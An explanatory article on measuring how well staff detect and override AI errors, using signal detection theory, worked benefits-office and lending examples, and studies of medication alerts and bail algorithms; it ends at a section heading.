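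For staff who catch 400 errors and make 400 needless overrides, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(4.3%) is −1.71, so sensitivity is 1.71 and the criterion is 0.86. For staff who catch only 64 errors, both rates are 8% and *z*(8%) is −1.41, so sensitivity is 0 and the criterion is 1.41.

If staff catch all 800 errors and make no needless overrides, the formula fails because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The detection rate is then 800.5/801, the false override rate is 0.5/9,201, and sensitivity is about 7.1. Perfect performance on 100 recommendations, 8 of them wrong, would give only about 4.1, so near-perfect scores depend heavily on the number of cases.

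Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to the oversight that laws such as the AI Act require. They argue that oversight can only be effective if people reliably detect errors, and that the theory helps to identify factors in the task, the system or the person that affect how well people detect errors and how readily they report those they suspect. They consider the approach straightforward for inaccurate outputs. They also extend it to unfair outputs, but someone must then first choose a standard of fairness, as in the job-interview example.

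Low sensitivity and an overly high criterion have different remedies. Low sensitivity may call for better information about each case, or more time to examine it. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI had extracted. How well they detected errors depended on both the information they received beforehand and the way the task presented the extracted information. If sensitivity is adequate but the criterion is too high, staff may already notice errors but be unwilling to act on them, for instance because overrides require extra paperwork.

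### The best override rate is often not the error rate

Signal detection theory also shows that matching the two rates is a poor target. Under the standard model, which assumes normal curves with equal spread, the best criterion is

*c* = ln[(1 − *e*)/(*k*·*e*)]/*d′*

where *k* is how much worse it is to miss an error than to override a right output.

The staff who catch half the errors have a sensitivity of 1.71 and a criterion of 0.86. If a missed error and a needless override are equally bad, their best criterion is 1.43, at which they would override only about 3.3% of recommendations. They would catch about 227 errors instead of 400, but they would make about 103 needless overrides instead of 400, so wrong decisions would fall from 800 to about 676. If missing an error is ten times as bad as a needless override, the same staff should override about 22% of recommendations. The best override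 rate could therefore be far below or far above the 8% error rate, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people take AI advice and reaches a compatible result. In its model, a tendency to accept the advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can do harm when the person is more accurate. A positive criterion there means a tendency to reject advice, the opposite of its meaning here, so anyone comparing criteria across studies needs to check what each study treats as the signal.

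The criterion can also change without any change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people in the UK judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with AI help but received no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying a theme was present, whereas those who only explored the evidence did not differ significantly from those without help. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

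That experiment shows why accuracy is an incomplete measure. In a benefits office, a similar shift could mean more wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful payments, with no change in the total number of mistakes. The result does not show how readily people override an AI, because the signal was the theme itself rather than an AI error. The finding also needs confirmation among professionals, since the participants were members of the public who completed only 20 puzzles each, 10 of them for training.

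For routine reports, *d* and *f*, given with the counts behind them, are probably more useful than *d′* and *c*, since managers can understand them without knowing the theory. Sensitivity becomes valuable when a deployer compares teams that override at very different rates. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that testing empirically whether overseers detect and correct errors takes considerable expertise, and that results may not transfer from one setting to another. High sensitivity among fraud investigators would therefore be weak evidence of how well caseworkers detect errors when assessing housing benefit.

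### Breaking the rates down

If staff know where the system is weak, they should override it more often there. A deployer can check this by calculating the override and error rates separately for each type of case. Suppose 2,000 of the benefits office's 10,000 claims come from self-employed people, whose irregular income the AI handles badly.

| | Self-employed claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
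| Recommendations | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 480 (24%) | 320 (4%) |
| Overrides | 160 (8%) | 640 (8%) |
| Most errors staff can have caught | 160 | 320 |

Staff override 8% of claims of each type, so they do not adjust to the difference in error rates. Across all claims, the override and error rates match, which left open the possibility that staff had caught every error. The breakdown by type shows that they caught at most 480 of the 800 errors, or 60%, and that at least 320 of their overrides must have been needless. The office can establish this from the counts alone, without reviewing any overrides.

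Suppose instead that staff override 24% of self-employed claims and 4% of the others. Their reliance now matches the AI's reliability on each type, but they may still be picking claims at random within each type. If so, they catch only about 128 of the 800 errors. Across all claims, their detection rate is 16% and their false override rate is 7.3%. The detection rate is higher only because staff know which type of claim is riskier, but the gap could be mistaken for an ability to recognise errors. The office would notice this if it calculated *d* and *f* within each type, because the two would then be equal.

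The same method works for the AI's stated confidence. A deployer can group outputs into high, medium and low confidence and see whether staff override more often as confidence falls. It should first check that the error rate also rises, because confidence labels can mislead, as some did in the logic-puzzle experiment. If the labels are accurate, more frequent overrides at low confidence show that staff use the labels, but not that staff can spot mistakes in high-confidence outputs. The detection rate among those outputs is a better test of that.

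Breaking the rates down by what the AI recommended can also reveal problems. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 members of the public to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI was trained on data with too many dengue cases, and this disrupted participants' calibration. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be a system that recommends refusal too often. Staff could have a high detection rate for wrongful approvals and a low one for wrongful refusals, which the average would not show. But each further breakdown leaves fewer errors in each group, so a deployer should decide in advance which groups matter most.

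### Evidence from medication alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides in real work for more than two decades. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can prescribe the drug anyway. This software usually applies fixed rules and often would not count as AI today, but staff face the same choice of whether to accept or override an output. A warning that is irrelevant to the patient is a wrong output, so overriding it is appropriate reliance.

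*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. For drug interactions alone, the appropriate share ranged from 0% to 95%. All five studies that examined harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

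Most of these studies reviewed only overrides, which makes it impossible to calculate *d* and *f*. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) is an exception. In it, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, including some that doctors had followed.

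| | Doctor overrode the alert | Doctor followed the alert | Reviewers could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert irrelevant** | 340 | 8 | 6 |
| **Alert relevant** | 15 | 13 | 0 |

Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, almost exactly the share that were wrong (92.7%). They overrode at least 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts, a detection rate of at least 96%, but also 15 of the 28 relevant ones, a false override rate of 54%. Park and colleagues report that 92.4% of the doctors' responses were appropriate, slightly less than the 92.7% they would have scored by overriding every alert.

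In signal detection terms, the doctors' sensitivity was about 1.7, roughly the same as that of the benefits staff who catch half the errors. Their criterion was about −0.9, compared with +0.86 for the benefits staff, which means they overrode very readily. That is understandable when more than nine in ten alerts are irrelevant, but the doctors also overrode about half of the relevant alerts, leaving patients without the protection those alerts offered.

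These figures are rough. With only 28 relevant alerts, the false override rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 70% even if the sample had been random, and it wasn't. Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant (kappa 0.47) and less on whether the doctor had responded appropriately (0.28). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

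Comparing this department with two studies that reviewed only overrides shows how little the override rate reveals about whether overrides are sound.

| Alerts | Share that doctors overrode | Overrides reviewed | Share of these that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions in primary care | 60% | 496 | 68.2% |
| Kidney-related alerts for outpatients | 78.2% | 289 | 29.4% |
| Selected alerts in the Seoul emergency department | 92.9% | 355 | 95.8% |

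The kidney figures come from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covered 4,120 alerts. Doctors in Seoul overrode a larger share of alerts than the doctors in that study, and far more of their overrides were justified.

The primary care figures come from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covered 24,849 alerts at practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Nobody reviewed the 40% of alerts that doctors accepted, so the detection rate is uncertain. If all the accepted alerts were relevant, doctors overrode every irrelevant alert and 32% of the relevant ones. If all the accepted alerts were irrelevant, doctors overrode 51% of the irrelevant alerts and every relevant one. This range also assumes that the reviewed overrides were typical, but they came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates.

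Some hospital studies also break overrides down by type of case. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* covers 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023, of which doctors overrode 98.9%. The rate was 98.5% for life-threatening reactions and 98.9% for others, which suggests that doctors paid little attention to the severity shown in the alert. They may have been right to do so, because alerts about severe reactions may be as likely as other alerts to be irrelevant, for instance if the patient has since taken the drug safely.

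*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports how often doctors overrode painkiller alerts based on patients' genes. Doctors overrode a smaller share of alerts for patients whose genes put them at higher risk (30%) than for those at lower risk (39%). Override rates varied much more between specialties, from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology. Rheumatologists may have had good reasons, since many of their patients need these drugs, but a hospital would have to review the cases to find out.

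Software design can also affect such comparisons. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's review system stopped 96.9% of prescriptions with mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those with warnings and 1.0% of those with reminders. The combined figure, 33%, is not close to any of these rates. If mandatory alerts are harder to bypass, the differences partly reflect how much freedom doctors had rather than how well they judged each alert.

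### Deciding what counts as an override

All these rates depend on how a deployer defines an override, and an obvious definition can give a badly wrong result. The emergency department's log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as followed because the doctor had removed or changed the order. When Park and colleagues checked the patients' records, they found that doctors had often issued the same prescription again. They counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, which reclassified at least 155 of the 182 "followed" alerts as overrides.

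A log can also overstate how often staff disregard warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts, or 92%. The most common reason they gave was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of the overrides, the doctors still prescribed the drug but said they were acting on the warning. If they did, they disregarded only about 37% of all alerts. A reason chosen from a menu is weak evidence that they did, so a hospital would have to check the patient's record for the blood test or the changed dose.

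Where there are more than two possible answers, staff can also replace a wrong output with another wrong one. Suppose the AI sets a weekly benefit at £90 when the correct amount is £120, and a caseworker changes it to £105. Lee's reject-on-wrong measure counts this as a success because the caseworker did not accept the error, but the claimant still receives the wrong amount. A deployer should therefore report a correction rate as well, meaning the share of wrong outputs that end in a right decision. If staff override 400 of 800 wrong amounts but replace 100 of them with other wrong amounts, the detection rate is 50% and the correction rate is 37.5%. The detection rate shows whether staff notice errors, and the gap between the two shows whether they know how to fix them. (Lee also has a measure for changes from a wrong to a right answer, but it requires a record of what the person thought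 before seeing the AI's output.)

Drafts are harder to score, because staff may accept part of an output and change the rest. Suppose a language model drafts a letter refusing a benefit. The caseworker rewrites two paragraphs in a friendlier tone, corrects a date and overlooks a wrong income figure. If any edit counts as an override, this letter would be recorded as a caught error, even though the income figure that led to the refusal is still wrong. Counting changed words would be no better, because changing the tone alters far more words than correcting the income figure would.

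A more useful method is to list the parts of a draft that matter, such as the decision, the amount, the income figure, the deadline for appeal and the legal basis, and treat each as a separate output. A change counts as an override only if it alters the meaning of one of these parts. Suppose 1,000 letters contain 5,000 of these parts, of which 100 are wrong. If staff change 60 of the wrong parts and 49 of the 4,900 right ones, the detection rate is 60% and the false override rate is 1%, even if staff edited the wording of nearly every letter. The list should also include any information a letter must contain, so that a missing appeal deadline counts as a wrong output and adding it counts as detecting the error.

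## Finding out when the AI was wrong

A deployer can calculate its detection rate and false override rate only if it has a reference standard that shows which outputs were wrong. The main options are later outcomes, appeals and complaints, independent re-review, and expert panels.

| Reference standard | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Do not depend on a reviewer's opinion | Slow, and missing for many cases |
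| Appeals and complaints | Cheap, because the deployer already receives them | Come mostly from people who lost out and chose to object |
| Independent re-review | Possible for almost any case, whatever staff decided | Reviewers make mistakes too |
| Expert panel | More reliable on hard cases | Too expensive for large numbers |

### Choosing a reference standard

Later outcomes are most reliable for checking an AI's answer when they reveal a fact that was already true at the time of the decision, such as whether a patient had a tumour. They are less reliable for judging predictions, since a single default does not prove that a credit rating was wrong. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on assessing decisions, criticises scores based purely on outcomes more generally, because they ignore what the decision-maker had reason to believe.

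Appeals miss most errors. Suppose staff in the benefits office catch 400 of the AI's 800 errors, and 200 of the 400 they miss are wrongful refusals. People who receive too much money seldom complain, but if one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins, the office learns of 20 missed errors. Counting only those, it would report a detection rate of 400 out of 420, or 95%, when the true rate is 50%. Appeals can still show where errors cluster, and the EDPS recommends making them easy to use and feeding people's reports back into the system.

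An appeal can also succeed because of new evidence, such as a payslip the claimant had not sent before. The office must therefore decide in advance whether "wrong" means wrong given the evidence on file at the time or wrong in fact. The first definition is fairer to staff, and the second gives a better count of claimants who received the wrong decision.

In an independent re-review, another caseworker decides the case again without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. If the reviewer saw the output, a wrong suggestion could mislead them as easily as it misled the original caseworker, and the audit would then record the output as right and overstate the detection rate. A reviewer who works only from the file may lack information the original caseworker had, for instance from a phone call with the claimant.

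Expert panels can help when the outcome can never be known. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to such patients, but not to establish a single corrected answer for every patient. Because experts' time is expensive, a deployer might reserve panels for cases where ordinary reviewers disagree.

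### Why a refused loan leaves no answer

Outcomes are often missing because of the decision itself. In bail decisions, for example, a court can see whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, uses this example and gave the problem its name. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem while advising a small-loans company.

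Suppose a bank's AI recommends approving 700 of 1,000 loan applications and refusing 300. Loan officers make the final decisions.

| AI's recommendation | Officer's decision | Applications | What the bank later learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 640 | 608 repay, 32 default |
| Approve | Refuse | 60 | Nothing |
| Refuse | Approve | 40 | 30 repay, 10 default |
| Refuse | Refuse | 260 | Nothing |

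Officers refused 60 applicants whom the AI had recommended approving. In each case, the officer either caught an error by the AI, because the applicant would have defaulted, or turned away a good customer who would have repaid. The bank cannot tell which, because it never made the loan.

When the AI recommends approval, the bank therefore sees the 32 errors that officers missed but none of those they caught. The detection rate is 0% if all 60 refused applicants would have repaid, and 65% (60 out of 92) if all would have defaulted. When the AI recommends refusal, the bank sees the 30 errors that officers corrected but not the good applicants among the 260 it turned away, so the detection rate could be from 10% to 100%. Waiting for more loans to mature would not narrow either range.

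Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), who gets tested depends on patients' characteristics, doctors' judgement and available resources. If a radiologist dismisses an area that the AI marked and orders no biopsy, the hospital may not learn that the AI was right until a tumour appears much later, if at all.

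The problem is less serious in a benefits office than in lending, where no one can observe whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Whether a claimant qualifies usually depends on income, household and similar facts, which a reviewer can check even after a refusal.

### Recovering some of the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to approve some applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 1,967 small loans in Spain that the lender Monedo approved this way. Of these, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the 39,579 applications that Monedo had accepted in the normal way, 39% went bad. Anyone who judged applicants by the normal loans alone would have greatly underestimated how many were bad risks.

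Gathering this evidence was costly, because about 1,300 of the randomly approved loans went bad. A bank that only wants to check its officers could limit the cost by granting a small random share of the loans they refuse when the AI recommends approval. A court could hardly use the same method, because it would have to release dangerous defendants at random.

A cheaper remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar applicants who received loans. Kozodoi and colleagues found that this did little to improve the scoring models, but a related method was much better at estimating a model's accuracy. This method assigns probable outcomes to rejected applicants and calculates the model's performance on accepted and rejected applicants together. The typical error of the estimate fell from 0.12 to 0.01 on a common accuracy scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

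That could help a bank estimate its AI error rate, but it is less useful for judging whether overrides were justified. An officer may refuse an applicant because of a court judgment that is missing from the AI's data. Borrowers with the same recorded data are then a poor guide to whether the refused applicant would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where decision-makers know things the algorithm does not, and obtains only a range of possible answers unless it adds further assumptions.

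Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers avoids the need to know everything an officer knew. For this to work, a bank has to assign applications to officers more or less at random, so that each receives a similar mix. Suppose three officers each handle 1,000 applications that the AI recommended approving.

| Officer | Share approved | Share of approved loans that default |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 6% |
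| Middle | 80% | 7% |
| Lenient | 90% | 8% |

The default rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point rise in the approval rate, so extending the line gives an estimated default rate of 9% if an officer approved everyone. Each officer's 1,000 applicants should then include about 90 who would default. The strict officer approved 42 of them (6% of 700), which leaves about 48 among the 300 refused. That officer's detection rate is about 53% (48 of 90), and the false override rate is about 28% (252 of the 910 good applicants were refused).

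The bank never learns which 48 refusals were justified, and the result depends on extending the line correctly. The extension is short if some officers approve nearly everyone, but it becomes a guess if even the most lenient officer refuses a third of applicants.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this approach to 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear and one for arrest for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

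The way the court staffed its shifts made the assignment of judges close to random. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with different release rates and extrapolated to estimate that 14.7% of defendants would miss court or be arrested again if judges released everyone. They repeated the estimate for defendants below each risk score, which showed how the algorithm would have performed at any given release rate.

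They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Without this step, a lenient judge could look unskilled just for releasing more people. The comparison separates skill from leniency, much as signal detection theory separates sensitivity from the criterion.

At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than a random choice of whom to release. How often judges overrode the algorithm did not significantly predict whether they did better or worse than it, so a court that used override rates to find its best or worst judges would have learned little.

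The 69% figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the plausible range is roughly 41% to 97%. The 90% figure is more precise, with a standard error of 6 points, and a version that relied less on extending the line still put at least 87% of judges below the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues also tried assuming the best and the worst about every detained defendant, without using the assignment of judges, and found that the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

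Judges' performance in the first half of their cases helped to predict their performance in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise), so there were real differences between them. But even with almost 38,000 cases, the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify who was good. A bank with ten loan officers therefore could not use the method to appraise each of them.

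*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that seems to point the other way. The researchers randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on cash bail, the money a defendant must deposit before release. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 25% when the judge had, but seeing it did not significantly improve accuracy. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge.

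Randomisation allows this comparison even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number *T* would offend if released. For simplicity, assume the judge either releases or detains each one.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 750 | 740 |
| Released and offended | 150 | 140 |
| Detained | 250 | 260 |
| Detained but would have offended | *T* − 150 | *T* − 140 |
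| Detained needlessly | 400 − *T* | 400 − *T* |

The AI reduces harmful releases by 10 and leaves needless detentions unchanged, whatever *T* is. This calculation works only if showing the judge a recommendation does not directly change how the defendant behaves. The trial can show whether the AI helps overall, but not which overrides were right.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because an algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend detaining too many of them. The Dane County algorithm often recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended, and it was generally harsher than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted that harshness against it, while Angelova and colleagues compared algorithm and judges at equal release rates, which removed differences in strictness.

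### When the AI predicts the wrong thing

Even a known outcome can be the wrong test of a decision, because AI systems usually predict something organisations already record, such as a new arrest, while staff may be pursuing a broader aim, such as public safety. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, call this gap outcome measurement error and warn that it can make a sound decision to override the AI look like under-reliance.

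Their examples include a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have reported overriding it partly because their concern is whether the child is safe now. If a worker investigates an immediate danger despite a low score and the child never enters foster care, simply comparing the score with the outcome would make the AI look right and the worker wrong.

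The mistake can also go unnoticed when staff and the AI agree. If a child with a low score suffers abuse but does not enter foster care, the score was right by the tool's own measure, and a worker who accepted it would count as an example of appropriate reliance.

Successful interventions also make overrides look less justified than they were, and the distortion grows as the help becomes more effective. Suppose social workers override 100 low scores and investigate, and 30 of those children would otherwise have come to harm. If the help that follows protects 20 of them, the records show harm to only 10. An analyst using those records would conclude that 10% of the overrides were justified, when the true figure is 30%.

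Guerdan and colleagues fear that organisations will respond by pressing staff to follow a tool with the wrong aim. But staff could also defend any override afterwards by appealing to some broader purpose. Which aims count is a legal or policy question. Guerdan and colleagues mention judges who release young defendants despite high risk scores because they see youth as reducing culpability. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so reduced culpability would not have justified an override there.

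A deployer should therefore write down the aim of the decision before it looks at the results, and have reviewers judge a sample of overrides against that aim. It can also check whether its conclusion holds for other outcomes. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes, and got similar results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as in their original analysis.

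### Sampling the cases that staff accepted

Re-review is probably the best reference standard for the benefits office, and it doesn't have to cover all 10,000 claims. The office could re-review all 800 overrides and a random 600 of the 9,200 recommendations that staff accepted.

| | Total | Re-reviewed | Result | Estimate for the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 800 | 800 | 400 justified | 400 errors caught |
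| Accepted recommendations | 9,200 | 600 | 26 wrong | About 400 errors missed |

The 26 errors are 4.3% of the accepted sample, which suggests about 400 missed errors among the 9,200 accepted cases. Staff therefore caught about 400 of 800 errors, a detection rate of 50%. Because the sample could by chance contain unusually many or few errors, the true share of wrong recommendations among accepted cases could plausibly be between 3.0% and 6.3%. That range corresponds to about 270 to 580 missed errors and a detection rate of about 59% to 41%.

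The re-review needs to include accepted recommendations because all the missed errors are among them. Overrides are visible in the log, but a wrong recommendation that staff accept looks the same there as a right one. Re-reviewing only the overrides would leave the same gap as in the example of the two banks. A random sample of 10% of all decisions, the share the EDPS gives as an example, would contain about 920 accepted recommendations and 80 overrides.

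A small audit can be falsely reassuring. If the office checked only 60 accepted cases and found no errors, up to about 5% of accepted recommendations could still be wrong. That would be 460 missed errors in a month.

The office could also split the same 1,400 re-reviews differently, checking a random 200 overrides and 1,200 accepted recommendations. This would shrink the margin of error on the detection rate from about 9 percentage points to about 7, because most of the uncertainty comes from the accepted cases.

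### Why rare errors are expensive to study

The precision of a detection rate depends mainly on how many wrong outputs the reviewers find, however many cases they read. With a simple random sample of all outputs, the number of wrong outputs needed is roughly

*n* = 1.96² · *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*²

where *d* is the detection rate and *m* is the margin of error. The factor 1.96 gives the usual 95% level of confidence. For a detection rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 96. The office then has to divide by the AI error rate to find how many cases to re-review.

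| AI error rate | Random re-reviews needed to find about 96 errors |
|---|---|
| 8% | 1,200 |
| 2% | 4,800 |
| 0.5% | 19,200 |

The less often the AI is wrong, the more claims the office has to re-review to find out whether staff catch its mistakes. At an error rate of 2%, it would have to re-review nearly half of a month's claims. It could instead re-review 400 a month and combine a year's results, but it might then not notice until winter that staff had become less vigilant in the spring.

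Reviewers can also save effort by sampling more heavily where errors are common. In the earlier example, 24% of recommendations on self-employed claims were wrong, so 400 re-reviews there would yield about 96 errors. The result would apply only to those claims. To estimate the rate for the whole office, reviewers would also have to sample other claims and weight each group by its true size. Deployers can avoid a shortage of errors by planting them, because they then know the right answers and choose how many errors to include.

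### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers' own mistakes matter most when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose a reviewer correctly identifies all 26 wrong recommendations in the sample of 600 but also marks 2% of the 574 right ones as wrong, which adds about 11 or 12 false alarms. The office would then estimate about 575 missed errors instead of 400, and a detection rate of 41% instead of 50%. A 2% reviewer error rate can therefore distort the result as much as the whole margin of sampling error.

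Mistakes in the other direction make staff look better. If the reviewer raises no false alarms but overlooks a quarter of the errors, the estimated detection rate rises to about 57%. A second reviewer should therefore check a random sample of the recommendations the first called right and all of those the first called wrong, which adds little work because there are few of them. The second reviewer should not know the first one's answers.

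For decisions with serious effects on people, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check each case independently, and that institutions record how often the checkers agree and have a documented way to break ties. The same arrangements would suit an audit, but the office should keep the original answers as well as the final one, because the final answer alone can hide how doubtful a case was.

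An office whose reviewers disagree, as those in the Seoul emergency department did, can report the detection rate as a range. Suppose two reviewers agree that 20 of the 600 accepted recommendations were wrong and disagree about another 12. The detection rate is about 57% if all 12 were right and 45% if all 12 were wrong. Some disagreement reflects unclear rules more than careless reviewing. If most of the 12 involve the same rule, such as how to treat irregular income, the office should clarify that rule before judging how well staff apply it.

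## Recording staff judgment before they see the AI's answer

Even with a perfect reference standard, a log of outputs and final decisions does not show what staff would have decided without the AI. A caseworker who approves a claim that the AI recommended approving may have followed the recommendation or reached the same answer alone. Researchers tell these apart by asking for a decision twice. The caseworker records a first answer before seeing the AI's output. The software then locks that answer and displays the output, and the caseworker records a final answer.

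This two-step procedure is standard in research. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Four presented the AI's advice together with the task, and some of these compared both arrangements.

### Separating influence from agreement

Suppose the benefits office uses the procedure on 1,000 claims, each of which it should either approve or refuse. Reviewers later find that the AI was wrong on 80. For simplicity, assume that staff never change an answer that matches the AI's.

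| First answer | AI's recommendation | Claims | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 770 | 770 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Staff changed their answer to match the AI's recommendation in 135 of the 1,000 claims. Their final answer matches it in 935, but 800 of those answers already matched before they saw the recommendation, so counting every match would overstate their reliance on the AI. Von Felten and colleagues point out that initial agreement is not evidence of reliance, because the person may have come to the same view independently.

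The procedure also shows where missed errors come from. Staff accepted 60 of the 80 wrong recommendations, a detection rate of 25%. In 30 of those cases the caseworker had already made the same mistake alone. In the other 30 the caseworker had the right answer but switched to the AI's. An ordinary log would count all 60 as over-reliance, as would the older way of classifying decisions, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of the experiments. But the two groups probably need different remedies, because training in the benefit rules might prevent the shared mistakes but would do less for caseworkers who know the rules and still defer to the AI.

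The first answers also give an estimate of how well staff perform without the AI. Those answers were right on 820 claims, the AI's on 920, and the final answers on 895. The AI therefore helped the staff, but the office would have made fewer mistakes by following it every time.

### Four measures and how to read them

Researchers calculate several measures from the two answers. Four of the most common are below, with their values in the benefits office.

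| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Share of all final answers that match the AI's | 935 of 1,000, or 0.94 |
| Switch fraction | Share of initial disagreements in which staff changed to the AI's answer | 135 of 200, or 0.68 |
| Relative AI reliance | Where the first answer was wrong and the AI right, the share of cases in which staff switched | 105 of 150, or 0.70 |
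| Relative self-reliance | Where the first answer was right and the AI wrong, the share of cases in which staff kept their answer | 20 of 50, or 0.40 |

Studies don't always define the switch fraction in the same way. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), define it in one place as a share of initial disagreements and in another as a share of all recommendations. In the benefits office the result would be 68% by the first definition and 13.5% by the second, so anyone comparing two published figures should check what the researchers divided by.

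Neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction depends on whether the AI was right. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and about half the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review report them. The two need to be read together, because a caseworker who always switches scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, and one who never switches scores the reverse.

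If staff switch to the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, the two measures add up to 1. In the benefits office, staff switched in 70% of disagreements when the AI was right and 60% when it was wrong, so the measures add up to 1.10. The relative AI reliance score of 0.70 therefore mostly reflects a general readiness to switch. In signal detection terms, the staff's sensitivity in these disagreements is only about 0.27.

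Even that small difference might be due to chance. Staff made 1,000 decisions twice, but only 50 claims count towards relative self-reliance, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. The measured gap between the two switching rates is 10 percentage points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 25. An office that wants to know if its staff can tell good recommendations from bad ones would need many more claims, or claims on which staff and the AI disagree more often.

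Campagner and colleagues criticise the two relative measures partly because each uses only a fraction of the cases. They prefer odds ratios calculated with all the cases. For wrong advice, their ratio compares how often people gave up a right answer with how often they kept it. In the benefits office, staff gave up a right answer in 30 claims and kept it in 20, so the ratio is about 1.5. But the other 950 claims add no examples of how staff respond when they are right and the AI is wrong, so the result is about as uncertain as before.

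All four measures suit decisions with a fixed set of answers. Where the output is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the AI's answer:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |AI's answer − first answer|

If a caseworker first sets a weekly benefit at £100, sees that the AI suggests £120, and settles on £115, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. That figure is the same whether the correct amount is £100 or £120, so the office still has to compare the final amount with the reference standard.

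### Influence on clinicians in four medical studies

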